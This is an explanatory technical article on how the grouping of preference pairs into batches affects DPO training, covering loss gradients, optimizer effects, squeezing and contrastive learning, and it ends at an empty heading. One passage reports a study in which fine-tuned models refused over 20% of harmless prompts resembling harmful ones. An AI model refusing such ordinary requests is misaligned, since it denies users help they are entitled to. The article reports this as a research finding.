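# How minibatch composition shapes the outcome of preference optimization

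## What is a batch in preference optimization, and in what ways can its makeup vary?

Preference optimization is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons between responses. It usually follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen response that a human or another model judged better, and a rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

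*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-reward responses. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function on the pairs. Like almost all neural network training, it processes the data in small groups called batches (short for minibatches) and updates the model's parameters once per batch. Software normally fills the batches at random, and most papers report batch size without discussing what the batches contain.

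### The DPO loss and the weight on each pair

DPO measures change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. For a prompt x and a response y, the implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the model being trained, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, and β is a positive constant. A large β keeps the model close to the reference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.03 to 0.1, though some recent work goes down to 0.01.

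The margin of a pair, m, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, σ(m) is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response. The loss is therefore small when the chosen response has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one.

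What the loss does to the model depends on its gradient. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, derives it in a few lines. The derivative of log σ(m) with respect to m is σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so m can change only through the two log-probabilities under the model in training. Hence

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x) )

with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Training steps against the gradient, which cancels the leading minus sign. The expression in the large brackets is a direction in parameter space, the one that raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The scalar β·σ(−m) is the weight on that direction. Lambert labels σ(−m) "how wrong" the model is, and three margins show why.

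| Margin m | Loss | σ(−m) | Weight β·σ(−m) at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 (right order) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.012 |

A pair at margin −2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of a pair at margin 2. In a batch of three pairs with margins −2, 0 and 2, the misranked pair would carry 59% of the total weight. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight. The weights differ only once training makes the margins differ.

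A pair's influence also depends on the magnitude of its direction vector, not just its weight. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). Longer responses therefore have more terms in their gradients, and two pairs with equal margins can change the parameters by quite different amounts.

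### From pairs to updates

To make one update, the training software computes the gradient of each pair in the batch and averages them. An optimizer then uses the average to change the parameters, and the learning rate sets the size of that change. Before each epoch, which is one pass through the whole dataset, the software usually shuffles the data and splits the shuffled list into consecutive batches. The Trainer class in Hugging Face's widely used open-source training software does this by default, according to a reply in the forum thread *Does masked language model training script does random shuffle on the dataset?* Hugging Face's DPO trainer builds on that class. Anyone who wants a particular order has to turn off shuffling as well as sort the file.

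A batch is often too large to fit in the hardware's memory, so the software splits it into microbatches, each small enough for one device to process at once. It adds up the gradients from successive microbatches and updates the parameters only when the batch is complete, a technique called gradient accumulation. *Batch Size*, a documentation page for the training library MaxText, gives the batch size as the number of examples per device times the number of devices times the number of accumulation steps.

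Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recent setup in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They train on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with machine-scored responses. Each of four GPUs processes a microbatch of one pair at a time and accumulates gradients over 32 steps before each update, which makes a batch of 1 × 4 × 32 = 128 pairs. One epoch takes about 469 updates.

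The learning rate in these runs climbs to a peak between 1e-6 and 4e-6 during the first tenth of training, then falls linearly towards zero. By update 450 it is down to about 5% of the peak. Other things being equal, a pair near the end of the epoch therefore moves the model far less than it would have at update 50, which is one reason a pair's position in training can matter.

Batches of 128 are common but not standard. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses 128 on UltraFeedback and, following the original DPO work, 64 on a dataset from Anthropic. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) uses 16 in its baseline and between 24 and 32 in its own code. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains on several preference datasets in sequence. There, 9,000 pairs in batches of 32 give about 281 updates, while 7,000 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 8 give 875, about three times as many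 from a smaller dataset. Any comparison of batch sizes over one epoch therefore also compares different numbers of updates.

### Selection, order and grouping

Training involves three easily confused choices about the data. Selection determines which pairs the model trains on, order determines when it sees each pair, and grouping determines which pairs are used in the same update.

Take a toy dataset of eight pairs, four easy (E1 to E4) and four hard (H1 to H4), where a hard pair is one that the model struggles to rank correctly. With batches of two, one epoch makes four updates. Here are three arrangements:

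| Arrangement | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | E1, H1 | E2, H2 | E3, H3 | E4, H4 |
| Matched | E1, E2 | H1, H2 | E3, E4 | H3, H4 |
| Sorted | E1, E2 | E3, E4 | H1, H2 | H3, H4 |

Selection is the same in every row. Mixed and Matched differ completely in grouping, since no pair keeps its partner, but only slightly in order. Both use E1, E2, H1 and H2 in the first half of training, and no pair moves by more than one update. Matched and Sorted contain the same four batches and differ only in order. Mixed and Sorted differ in both grouping and order.

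Most curriculum experiments compare Mixed with Sorted. (A curriculum is a planned order of training data, usually from easy to hard.) Sorting a dataset by difficulty and cutting it into consecutive batches puts the hard pairs late in training and also groups them in the same batches. If the resulting model is better or worse than one trained on shuffled data, that result alone isn't enough to tell which change was responsible.

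Filtering is a different intervention. Dropping H1 to H4 from the toy dataset changes selection. It also halves the number of updates, unless training goes through the easy pairs twice.

All of these variations occur in real experiments. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four models on randomly ordered pairs, on the same pairs sorted from easy to hard, and on the easiest 50% or 60% in shuffled order. They credit the gains mainly to leaving out the hard pairs. Their sorted runs differ from the random ones in both order and grouping, and their filtered runs differ in selection and in the number of updates. They also tried batches that combined a fixed share of pairs drawn at random from the dataset with pairs from the sorted list. This is closer to a test of grouping, but it still changes when many of the pairs appear in training.

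An experimenter cannot change the grouping and keep the order exactly the same, because a pair that joins a different batch may have to move to a different update. In the toy example, the shift is one update out of four. With 469 updates, an experimenter can make the shift negligible, or can randomize the order of the batches under both groupings so that timing differences average out.

### What can differ from batch to batch

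Large batches drawn at random tend to have similar makeup. If half the pairs in a big dataset are hard, about 95% of random batches of 128 will contain between 41% and 59% hard pairs. In batches of 8, the share regularly ranges from a quarter to three quarters. Batches of 128 will therefore differ strongly in makeup only if someone arranges it on purpose or some feature of the software or the data file causes it by accident.

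Batches vary most obviously in their prompts. A batch may contain only algebra problems, or it may mix algebra with cooking and legal questions. Preference datasets usually combine several sources, and prompts from the same source are often similar. *SP^2DPO* (2026) notes that the prompts in UltraFeedback come from several public collections, including UltraChat, ShareGPT and TruthfulQA. If a dataset file is ordered by source and not shuffled, each batch will come almost entirely from one source.

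A pair's source also includes the models that wrote its responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose the first uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. By the paper's formula, a classifier that looked only at bullet points would pick out the chosen response 75% of the time. Pooling many generating models weakens such cues across a dataset. It would not weaken them within a batch whose pairs all came from the same two models, although Curci and colleagues did not test such batches.

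A batch can also contain the same prompt more than once. This almost never happens with the usual version of UltraFeedback, because each prompt yields a single pair. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that each prompt comes with four scored responses, of which the best becomes the chosen response and a random other the rejected one. Other datasets have several pairs per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) makes three by setting one chosen response against three rejected ones, and one experiment in the original DPO work made six. Even then, shuffling usually puts pairs from the same prompt in different batches. With 60,000 pairs, three to a prompt, only about a quarter of random batches of 128 would contain any two pairs with the same prompt. In contrast, one variant of *GroupDPO* (2026) averages the DPO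 loss over every combination of a good and a bad response to a prompt, so all of them enter the same update.

Grouping by response length is the easiest kind of grouping to introduce by accident. When a device processes several responses together, the software pads the shorter ones with filler, which wastes computation. Hugging Face therefore offers a setting, off by default, that groups examples of similar length. An engineer may turn it on only for speed, but the batches will then differ systematically in length, and perhaps also in topic and difficulty, since proofs are longer than greetings.

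Pair difficulty is the property researchers have studied most, and they measure it in several ways. The score gap is the difference between the scores that annotators or a reward model gave the two responses, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) counts pairs with a larger gap as easier. Held-out DPO loss is the loss on a pair under a model trained with DPO on other pairs. Gao and colleagues train on one half of the data and score the other half. Prompt complexity is how demanding the prompt is on its own. The closest measure in the DPO literature may be prompt difficulty in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), which is high when a model's own sampled responses to the prompt earn a low average reward. These measures can disagree. For example, a hard mathematics prompt may well come with an easy pair if one answer is correct and the other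 is absurd.

### The question, stated precisely

Two training runs can share the same starting model, set of pairs, batch size, number of updates, β and learning-rate schedule, but divide the pairs into batches differently. If both runs spread each kind of pair evenly over training, do their final models differ?

Changing how examples are grouped into batches always changes the outcome slightly, since even two random shuffles of the same data lead to slightly different parameters. The useful question is whether the average result over several runs with one grouping differs from the average with another by more than reshuffling alone would produce.

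The effect of grouping may also depend on how the result is measured. Across the learning rates and values of β that Mahadik and colleagues tried, a lower DPO loss on held-out pairs correlated only weakly with better benchmark scores (rank correlations between 0.10 and 0.18), so a grouping that lowers the loss might not improve the model's answers. Other settings have to stay fixed when groupings are compared, because the differences they cause could easily hide a modest effect of grouping. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of learning rate and β ended about 295 points apart on an Elo scale (a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons), whereas the gain from DPO over the starting model was 176 points.

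## Do pairs in the same batch affect one another under the standard DPO loss?

The standard DPO loss has no term that compares one pair with another. Under plain gradient descent, the way pairs are grouped into batches therefore has only a small effect, which shrinks as the learning rate falls. But most DPO training uses the Adam optimizer, often with gradient clipping, and both transform the batch gradient so that one pair's contribution depends on the other pairs in its batch.

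### One term per pair

*Direct Preference Optimization* defines the loss as an expected value over single preference pairs. On a batch of B pairs, this becomes

L = (1/B) · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_B), where ℓᵢ = −log σ(mᵢ)

The margin mᵢ depends only on pair i's own prompt and responses. A batch loss of this kind, an average of terms that each depend on one pair only, is called separable. Its gradient is the average of the per-pair gradients:

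∇L = −(1/B) · Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) · φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the gradient of the margin, which equals β times the direction vector described earlier. Replacing one pair in a batch of 128 leaves the gradients of the other 127 unchanged.

Separability requires the network to process each response independently of the rest of the batch and the reference model to stay fixed. Ordinary language models meet the first condition because their normalization layers work within a sequence, not across examples. *TSO* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2024) does not keep the reference model fixed. It divides a preference dataset into three equal parts, trains on one part at a time and switches the reference model between parts, so pairs in an early part change the loss on pairs in a later one. The paper calls these parts "mini-batches", but each holds about 10,000 of the 30,000 pairs, while a batch in the usual sense holds 256.

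### One update or two

A separable loss does not make grouping irrelevant. Suppose two pairs have gradients g₁ and g₂, and let η be the step size per pair (the learning rate divided by the batch size). If the pairs share a batch, the parameters move by −η(g₁ + g₂). If they come in successive batches, pair 1 moves the parameters by −ηg₁ before the software computes the gradient of pair 2. At the new parameters that gradient is roughly g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of pair 2's loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move. The total movement is then approximately

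−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

The two schedules agree except for the last term. If the margins are linear in the parameters, that term has a simple form:

H₂g₁ = −σ(m₂) · σ(−m₂) · σ(−m₁) · (φ₁·φ₂) · φ₂

The inner product φ₁·φ₂ measures how much the two pairs push the parameters in the same direction. When it is zero, the pairs do not interact, however hard or easy they are.

A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the difference between updating on two pairs jointly and in succession. In this example, θ starts at 0, β and the learning rate η are both 1, and two identical pairs each have margin θ. Each pair starts with weight σ(0) = 0.5, so a joint update that sums their gradients moves θ to 1.0. In succession, the first pair moves θ to 0.5. The model has then already learned part of the preference, so the second pair's weight drops to σ(−0.5) = 0.3775 and θ ends at 0.8775.

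Now suppose the pairs are opposed, with margins θ and −θ, as when two annotators disagree about the same two responses. A joint update leaves θ at 0. If the pairs are used in succession, the first moves θ to 0.5. The second pair is then misranked, which raises its weight to 0.6225, and its update moves θ to −0.1225. Reversing the order gives +0.1225, so the model ends up slightly in favour of whichever pair came last.

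| Pairs | η | θ after one joint update | θ after two updates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1.0000 | 0.8775 | 0.1225 |
| Opposed | 1 | 0 | −0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Identical | 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.09875 | 0.00125 |
| Opposed | 0.1 | 0 | −0.00125 | 0.00125 |

Cutting η tenfold cuts the difference about a hundredfold, as the η² in the formula implies. The smaller step needs about ten times as many updates to cover the same distance, so the accumulated effect falls only tenfold.

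The example compares one update with two, but a fair test of grouping keeps the number of updates fixed. With four pairs in batches of two, {A, B} followed by {C, D} adds the term η²(H_C + H_D)(g_A + g_B). Under this grouping, A and B each interact with C and D, but not with each other. Under {A, C} followed by {B, D}, A interacts with B instead of C. So under plain gradient descent, pairs in the same batch do not affect one another within that update, and each pair affects only those in later batches.

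Measurements in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* allow a rough estimate of this effect's size in a real run. The experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, with batches of 24 and a peak learning rate of 2e-4. Based on the gradient recorded early in training at β = 0.075, one update at the peak rate should raise the average margin of its own batch by about 0.03. That would lower the weight σ(−m) from 0.500 to about 0.492, or by 1.6%. Pairs in the next batch have less in common with the update, so their weights should change less on average. The estimate scales with the square of β, so it is more than fifty times smaller at β = 0.01.

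Real margins are not linear in the parameters. In the same experiments, a measure of the average margin gradient rose from about 250 to about 360 over the first epoch, so the linear approximation fails over the whole epoch. But that epoch had about 1,500 updates, so the approximation should hold well from one update to the next.

### How training on one pair changes predictions on another

Pairs clearly do affect one another over the course of training, or a model could not generalize. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this influence into three factors. After one small update on an example u, the change in the model's log-probabilities on another example o is approximately

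Δ log π(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

G(u) is the change that the loss pushes the model to make in its outputs on the trained example. K(o, u), the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two examples are for this particular model, using inner products between the gradients of the model's outputs on each. A(o) converts a change in logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) into a change in log-probabilities, and depends only on the model's current prediction for o.

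Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" on similar-looking images, including some 9s. After many updates, the network assigns images of 4s a noticeably higher probability of being 9s than of being most other digits.

For DPO, G pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the usual weight β·σ(−m). Summing over a batch gives the change in the margin of any pair k:

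Δm_k ≈ (η_lr/B) · Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) · (φᵢ·φ_k)

with η_lr the ordinary learning rate. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* derives an equivalent formula. Every term in the sum involves only pair k and one trained pair i. Pair i therefore contributes the same amount whatever else is in the batch, and pair k need not be in the batch at all. An algebra pair changes the margins of similar algebra pairs whether they share its batch, come 200 updates later or belong to the test set. To first order, then, similarity between pairs matters a great deal for what the model learns, but grouping does not.

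Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured such spillover in supervised fine-tuning. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process". Kernel similarity between the two kinds of prompt was high and fairly stable throughout training. When Lu and colleagues added an earlier training stage designed to reduce that similarity, the models refused fewer harmless prompts. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a correlation would, but the study tested imitation of refusals, not DPO, and measured kernel similarity on only 25 prompts of each kind.

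Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise found the kernel K relatively stable in the digit experiments. If K barely changes from one update to the next, moving a pair to a neighbouring batch barely changes its influence on other pairs.

### The squeezing effect

DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and this has a side effect that builds up over many pairs. A language model's probabilities for the next token must sum to 1. In an example with a four-token vocabulary, one gradient step (with η = 1, acting directly on the logits) lowers the log-probability of the least likely token, D.

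| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| D (rejected) | 0.010 | 0.002 |

D had only one percentage point to lose, yet A gained ten, nearly all from B and C. The step raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token's logit rises the most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that it occurs in logistic regression models. It is strongest when the rejected output was already unlikely and the distribution had a sharp peak.

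When the chosen and rejected tokens are at the same position after the same text, DPO's upward push on the chosen token exactly cancels the side effect of pushing down the rejected one. Once the two responses diverge, each later token in the rejected response has a different context, so no upward push offsets the downward push there. Most rejected responses in fixed datasets come from people or other models, so they are often unlikely under the model being trained, which is when squeezing is worst.

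Ren and Sutherland offer this as an explanation for likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's probability falls during DPO even as the margin grows. In their experiments, the probability of every response they tracked fell, including the chosen responses and variants of them. The lost probability went to outputs the model was already likely to produce.

Squeezing is cumulative, but under plain gradient descent, unlikely rejected responses would have nearly the same total effect whether they shared one batch or were spread over several. The formulas suggest that the number of very unlikely rejected responses in the dataset, and the weight each one gets, matter more than how they are grouped. This is an inference from the mathematics, since none of these experiments varied the grouping.

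Lowering the likelihood of rejected responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO gradient into a part that raises the likelihood of chosen responses and a part that lowers the likelihood of rejected ones. Early in training, the first part drives the model towards its eventual behaviour while the second restrains it, and later the roles reverse. On prompts unlike the training data, the second part helps shape behaviour late in training, which may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning. If the role of a rejected response changes during training, when it appears could matter more than which pairs share its batch.

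### Saturated pairs

At a margin of 5, a pair's weight σ(−m) is 0.0067, about 1% of its starting value. Such a pair is saturated. It adds almost nothing to the gradient but still counts toward B, the number of pairs the software divides by. If 64 of the 128 pairs in a batch are saturated, the batch gradient is roughly half as large as it would be if all 128 were like the other 64.

Under plain gradient descent, this dilution evens out across batches. Two batches of 128 pairs, each with 64 saturated pairs, move the parameters about as far as one fully active batch and one fully saturated batch, because every active pair contributes 1/128 of its gradient either way. The saturated pairs waste computation but don't reduce the total contribution of the others.

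How common saturation is depends heavily on β. The HelpSteer3 experiments in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* report the mean margin on validation pairs for runs of up to six epochs. Converted to the units used here, with β included in the margin, the figures are:

| β | Mean validation margin | σ(−m) at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.04 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
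| 0.075 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 3.69 | 0.02 |

At common values of β, an average pair kept between a third and two thirds of its starting weight. These averages cover pairs the model did not train on, so individual training pairs may well have saturated.

In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of models that process both images and text, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that partly saturated pairs cause a problem of their own. Pairs with σ(m) between 0.8 and 0.99 are, in their view, too easy to be informative but still have enough weight to contribute to the squeezing effect. Across that range, the weight falls from 40% to 2% of its starting value. Their method scales down the rejected response's part of the margin when the model already considers that response very unlikely. On the COCO image-captioning benchmark, the method scored 142.6 on the CIDEr metric, against 136.9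 for ordinary DPO. It also adds a modified stage of supervised fine-tuning, so the whole gain can't be credited to the reweighting, though Zhang and colleagues report, based on their ablations, that the reweighting was the main cause. Because the new weight depends only on the pair's own rejected response, the modified loss is still separable.

### Cancellation in the batch gradient

Averaging can make a batch gradient much smaller than the individual gradients. Suppose all B pairs have margin gradients of the same length. If they all point in the same direction, their average has that length too. If they are mutually perpendicular, the average is shorter by a factor of √B, and if half point one way and half the opposite way, it is zero.

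A training log usually records only the size of the combined gradient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* stresses that this figure includes "cross-pair alignment and cancellation" and does not reveal the size of a typical pair's gradient. At the start of the HelpSteer3 runs, for example, the combined gradient had a length of about 250. With batches of 24, the individual gradients could have a length of about 250 and all agree, have a length of about 1,225 and be unrelated, or be even larger and partly conflict. The analysis does not measure the individual gradients, so the extent of cancellation in those runs is unknown.

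When two conflicting pairs cancel inside a batch, the model loses little that it would have learned from separate updates under plain gradient descent, because the second update would undo most of the first. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.1, separate updates on the opposed pairs left the parameter 0.00125 from its starting point. Cancellation has larger consequences when the optimizer does more than multiply the batch gradient by a constant.

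### Adam and gradient clipping

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable rate. The simplest related method is the sign update, which moves each parameter by a fixed step s against the sign of its gradient, whatever the gradient's size.

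If two pairs in the same batch have gradients of +0.5 and −0.4 on one parameter, the gradients sum to +0.1 and the sign update moves the parameter by −s. If the pairs are in separate batches, the parameter moves by −s and then by +s, ending where it began, ignoring the small change in the second gradient after the first update. Plain gradient descent would give the same total movement both ways.

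The example can be doubled to four pairs, two with a gradient of +0.5 and two with −0.4. With two pairs in each batch, the number of updates is the same however the pairs are grouped.

| Grouping | Batch averages | Gradient descent | Sign update | Adam, if the pattern repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: (+0.5, −0.4) twice | +0.05, +0.05 | −0.10 × learning rate | −2s | about −2s |
| Matched: (+0.5, +0.5), (−0.4, −0.4) | +0.5, −0.4 | −0.10 × learning rate | 0 | about −0.22s |

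The last column assumes that the gradients stay constant and that Adam's averages cover many updates. The average gradient is then 0.05 under both groupings, but the square root of the average squared gradient is 0.05 with mixed batches and 0.45 with matched ones. The parameter therefore moves in the same direction under both, but about nine times more slowly with matched batches.

Unlike the η² term, this difference does not shrink relative to the total movement as the learning rate falls. It arises because the denominator contains the squares of batch gradients, and the square of an average depends on which pairs are averaged together. Matched batches should therefore slow learning most in the parameters where the groups' gradients differ. Averages over large random batches vary less from one batch to the next, so two random groupings should give nearly the same denominators.

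Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, proved that this kind of dependence can change the final solution. They studied a linear classifier with logistic loss, the same function of the margin that DPO uses, on data that the classifier can separate perfectly. Many solutions then fit the data, and the optimizer determines which one training approaches. Adam on the full dataset favours the solution with the largest margin relative to its single largest weight. Adam with one example per update can instead approach the solution with the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which they proved for datasets they constructed. According to earlier work they cite, stochastic gradient descent approaches the Euclidean solution at any batch size.

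A sign update with momentum takes the sign of a running average of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Baek and colleagues proved that this method approaches the same solution for any batch size if the momentum is close enough to 1. A long average mixes the +0.5 and −0.4 gradients before the optimizer takes the sign, even if they came from different batches. So the sign-update example is an extreme case, and Adam's momentum will soften the effect when different kinds of batches alternate quickly.

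The settings of these theorems differ considerably from DPO in practice. The theorems compare batch sizes rather than different groupings at a fixed size, they describe linear models, and they hold in the limit of infinite training, whereas DPO often runs for a single epoch.

Gradient clipping creates a more direct dependence. If the length of the batch gradient exceeds a threshold, clipping scales the whole gradient down to that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a batch contains two pairs, one with a gradient of length 4 and the other with a perpendicular gradient of length 0.4. Their average has a length of about 2.01, so clipping roughly halves it. The second pair's contribution drops from 0.20 to 0.10, whereas it would have stayed at 0.20 in a batch without the large gradient. Spreading large gradients across many batches would therefore shrink the contributions of more pairs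 than concentrating them in a few.

### Does DPO normalize for length?

Batches that differ in response length are one likely source of such large gradients. However, *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which compares five open preference datasets, describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized" in an appendix on its training setup. It concludes that DPO therefore avoids the instabilities that batch composition causes in supervised fine-tuning.

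Some supervised training code averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so an example's weight depends on the other examples in the batch. A 50-token answer gets 5% of the weight if it shares a batch with a 950-token answer, but half if it shares one with another 50-token answer. Djuhera and colleagues note that their training software avoids this in supervised fine-tuning by adding up the token losses.

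DPO also keeps a pair's weight independent of the other pairs in its batch, because the software computes one loss per pair and then averages over pairs. Length normalization is not the reason, since the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* never divides a response's summed log-probability by its length. Djuhera and colleagues trained with a separate, length-normalized version, which would be redundant if the standard loss were already normalized.

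Response length affects the standard and length-normalized losses differently. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a chosen response by 0.01 relative to the reference and leaves the rejected response unchanged. With the standard loss at β = 0.1, a 100-token response reaches a margin of 0.1 and a 1,000-token response a margin of 1.0. Their weights σ(−m) are 0.48 and 0.27, so the longer pair saturates sooner. Its gradient also has ten times as many terms. The length-normalized loss divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. With β = 5, the value Djuhera and colleagues used in most of their runs, both responses reach a margin of 0.05 and have the same weight.

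With or without length normalization, one pair's gradient does not depend on the length of another pair's responses. Under the standard loss, however, a batch of long responses can produce a much larger gradient than a batch of short ones, which can trigger clipping or enlarge Adam's denominators. Length normalization should reduce that variation, but Djuhera and colleagues did not compare batches of different makeup, so their results do not show by how much.

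## Why does the makeup of a batch matter so much in contrastive learning?

In contrastive learning, the wrong answers for each example come from the rest of the batch, so regrouping the data changes what the model has to tell apart. Researchers in that field have spent years working on how to choose which examples to batch together. DPO, by contrast, compares each chosen response only with the rejected response in its own pair.

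### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, a network that turns each input into a vector called an embedding. The data are matched pairs, such as a search query and a document that answers it, or a photograph and its caption. Training moves the embeddings of a query and its matching item (the positive) closer together and moves the query's embedding away from those of other items (the negatives). A search engine can then answer a new query by finding the documents with the nearest embeddings.

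The standard loss is InfoNCE. Let s_ij be the similarity between query i and item j, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. In a batch of B pairs, the loss on query i is

ℓᵢ = −log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ) )

The sum runs over all B items in the batch, and the temperature τ is a positive constant. The fraction is a softmax, which gives the probability that the model assigns to the correct item in a multiple-choice question with B options. The other B − 1 items are in-batch negatives. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that using these negatives saves memory because the encoder has already processed them for their own queries.

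With B = 2, the formula becomes −log σ((s₁₁ − s₁₂)/τ), which is the same logistic loss that DPO applies to the margin. In contrastive learning, however, the wrong answer comes from the other example in the batch, whereas in DPO it is the rejected response stored with the prompt in the dataset.

Take a batch of four at temperature 0.1, with a query whose positive has similarity 0.8.

| Similarities of the three negatives | Loss | Probability on the negatives |
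|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.74 | 52% |

The gradient of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is that negative's probability divided by τ. With respect to the positive's similarity, it is minus the total probability on the negatives, divided by τ. For the same query and positive, this second gradient is therefore about 520 times as strong in the bottom row as in the top row, purely because the other examples in the batch are different.

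In the middle row, the hard negative gets e⁷ (about 1,100) times the push of each easy one. It also contributes about as much to the loss as 1,100 easy negatives, so a batch of 1,024 with every negative at similarity 0 has a loss of only 0.30. At lower temperatures, the push depends more strongly on similarity. A negative at 0.7 gets 2.7 times the push of one at 0.6 when τ = 0.1, and 148 times when τ = 0.02.

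### Minibatch and full-batch optima

A dataset of N pairs has N² similarities between queries and items, but one epoch in batches of B uses only N × B of them. With about 25,000 pairs and batches of 64, that is about 0.25%. In *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) worked out when training on batches has the same optimum as training on the whole dataset at once.

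At the full-batch optimum, if the embeddings have d dimensions and the number of examples N is at most d + 1, every query has the same embedding as its positive. Any two different examples have similarity −1/(N − 1), so all the examples are equally far apart.

Their main theorem shows that the average loss over all possible batches of size B, for any B of at least 2, has the same minimizers as the full-batch loss, although the two losses are not proportional. A companion theorem shows that for batches of two, leaving even one possible batch out of the average gives a different minimizer from the full-batch one. They extend this second result to larger batches under further assumptions.

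Suppose a dataset has four examples, and every epoch uses the batches {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The loss is lowest when the embeddings of 1 and 2 point in opposite directions, and those of 3 and 4 do too. Because the loss never compares 1 with 3, these two can have identical embeddings without raising it, and a search engine could not then tell them apart. In the full-batch optimum, their similarity would be −1/3. Training on all six possible batches of two leads back to that optimum.

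Training on every possible batch of 64 is infeasible, but reshuffling the data before each epoch draws batches at random from all of them, so the expected loss equals the average in the main theorem. If the grouping stays fixed throughout training, the loss is not guaranteed to match that average.

The theorems assume that the embeddings are vectors of length 1 that can move independently. In practice one encoder produces them all, so an update that separates examples 1 and 2 will usually move 3 and 4 as well. Cho and colleagues point out that we can therefore conclude little about unseen data from their results. Most real datasets also have far more examples than embedding dimensions, but beyond N = d + 1 the proofs cover only N = 2d, and only for embeddings with a particular symmetry. The theorems also describe the optimum rather than what a model reaches after a few epochs.

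Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, analysed fixed batches for a wider family of losses. At the optimum, positives still coincide with their queries and the average similarity between different examples is unchanged, but those similarities are no longer equal, and their variance grows as the batches shrink. In the four-example case, the variance lies between 2/9 and 8/9, compared with zero for the full batch.

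Lee and colleagues trained image encoders on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and found that the variance fell from 0.165 with batches of 32 to 0.140 with batches of 512. These batches were random, so the experiment does not directly test the theorem about fixed batches. Adding a penalty on the variance improved classification accuracy, most of all with small batches, which suggests that some of the variance is harmful. They caution that the penalty can also suppress variation that reflects real structure in the data.

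### Filling batches with hard negatives

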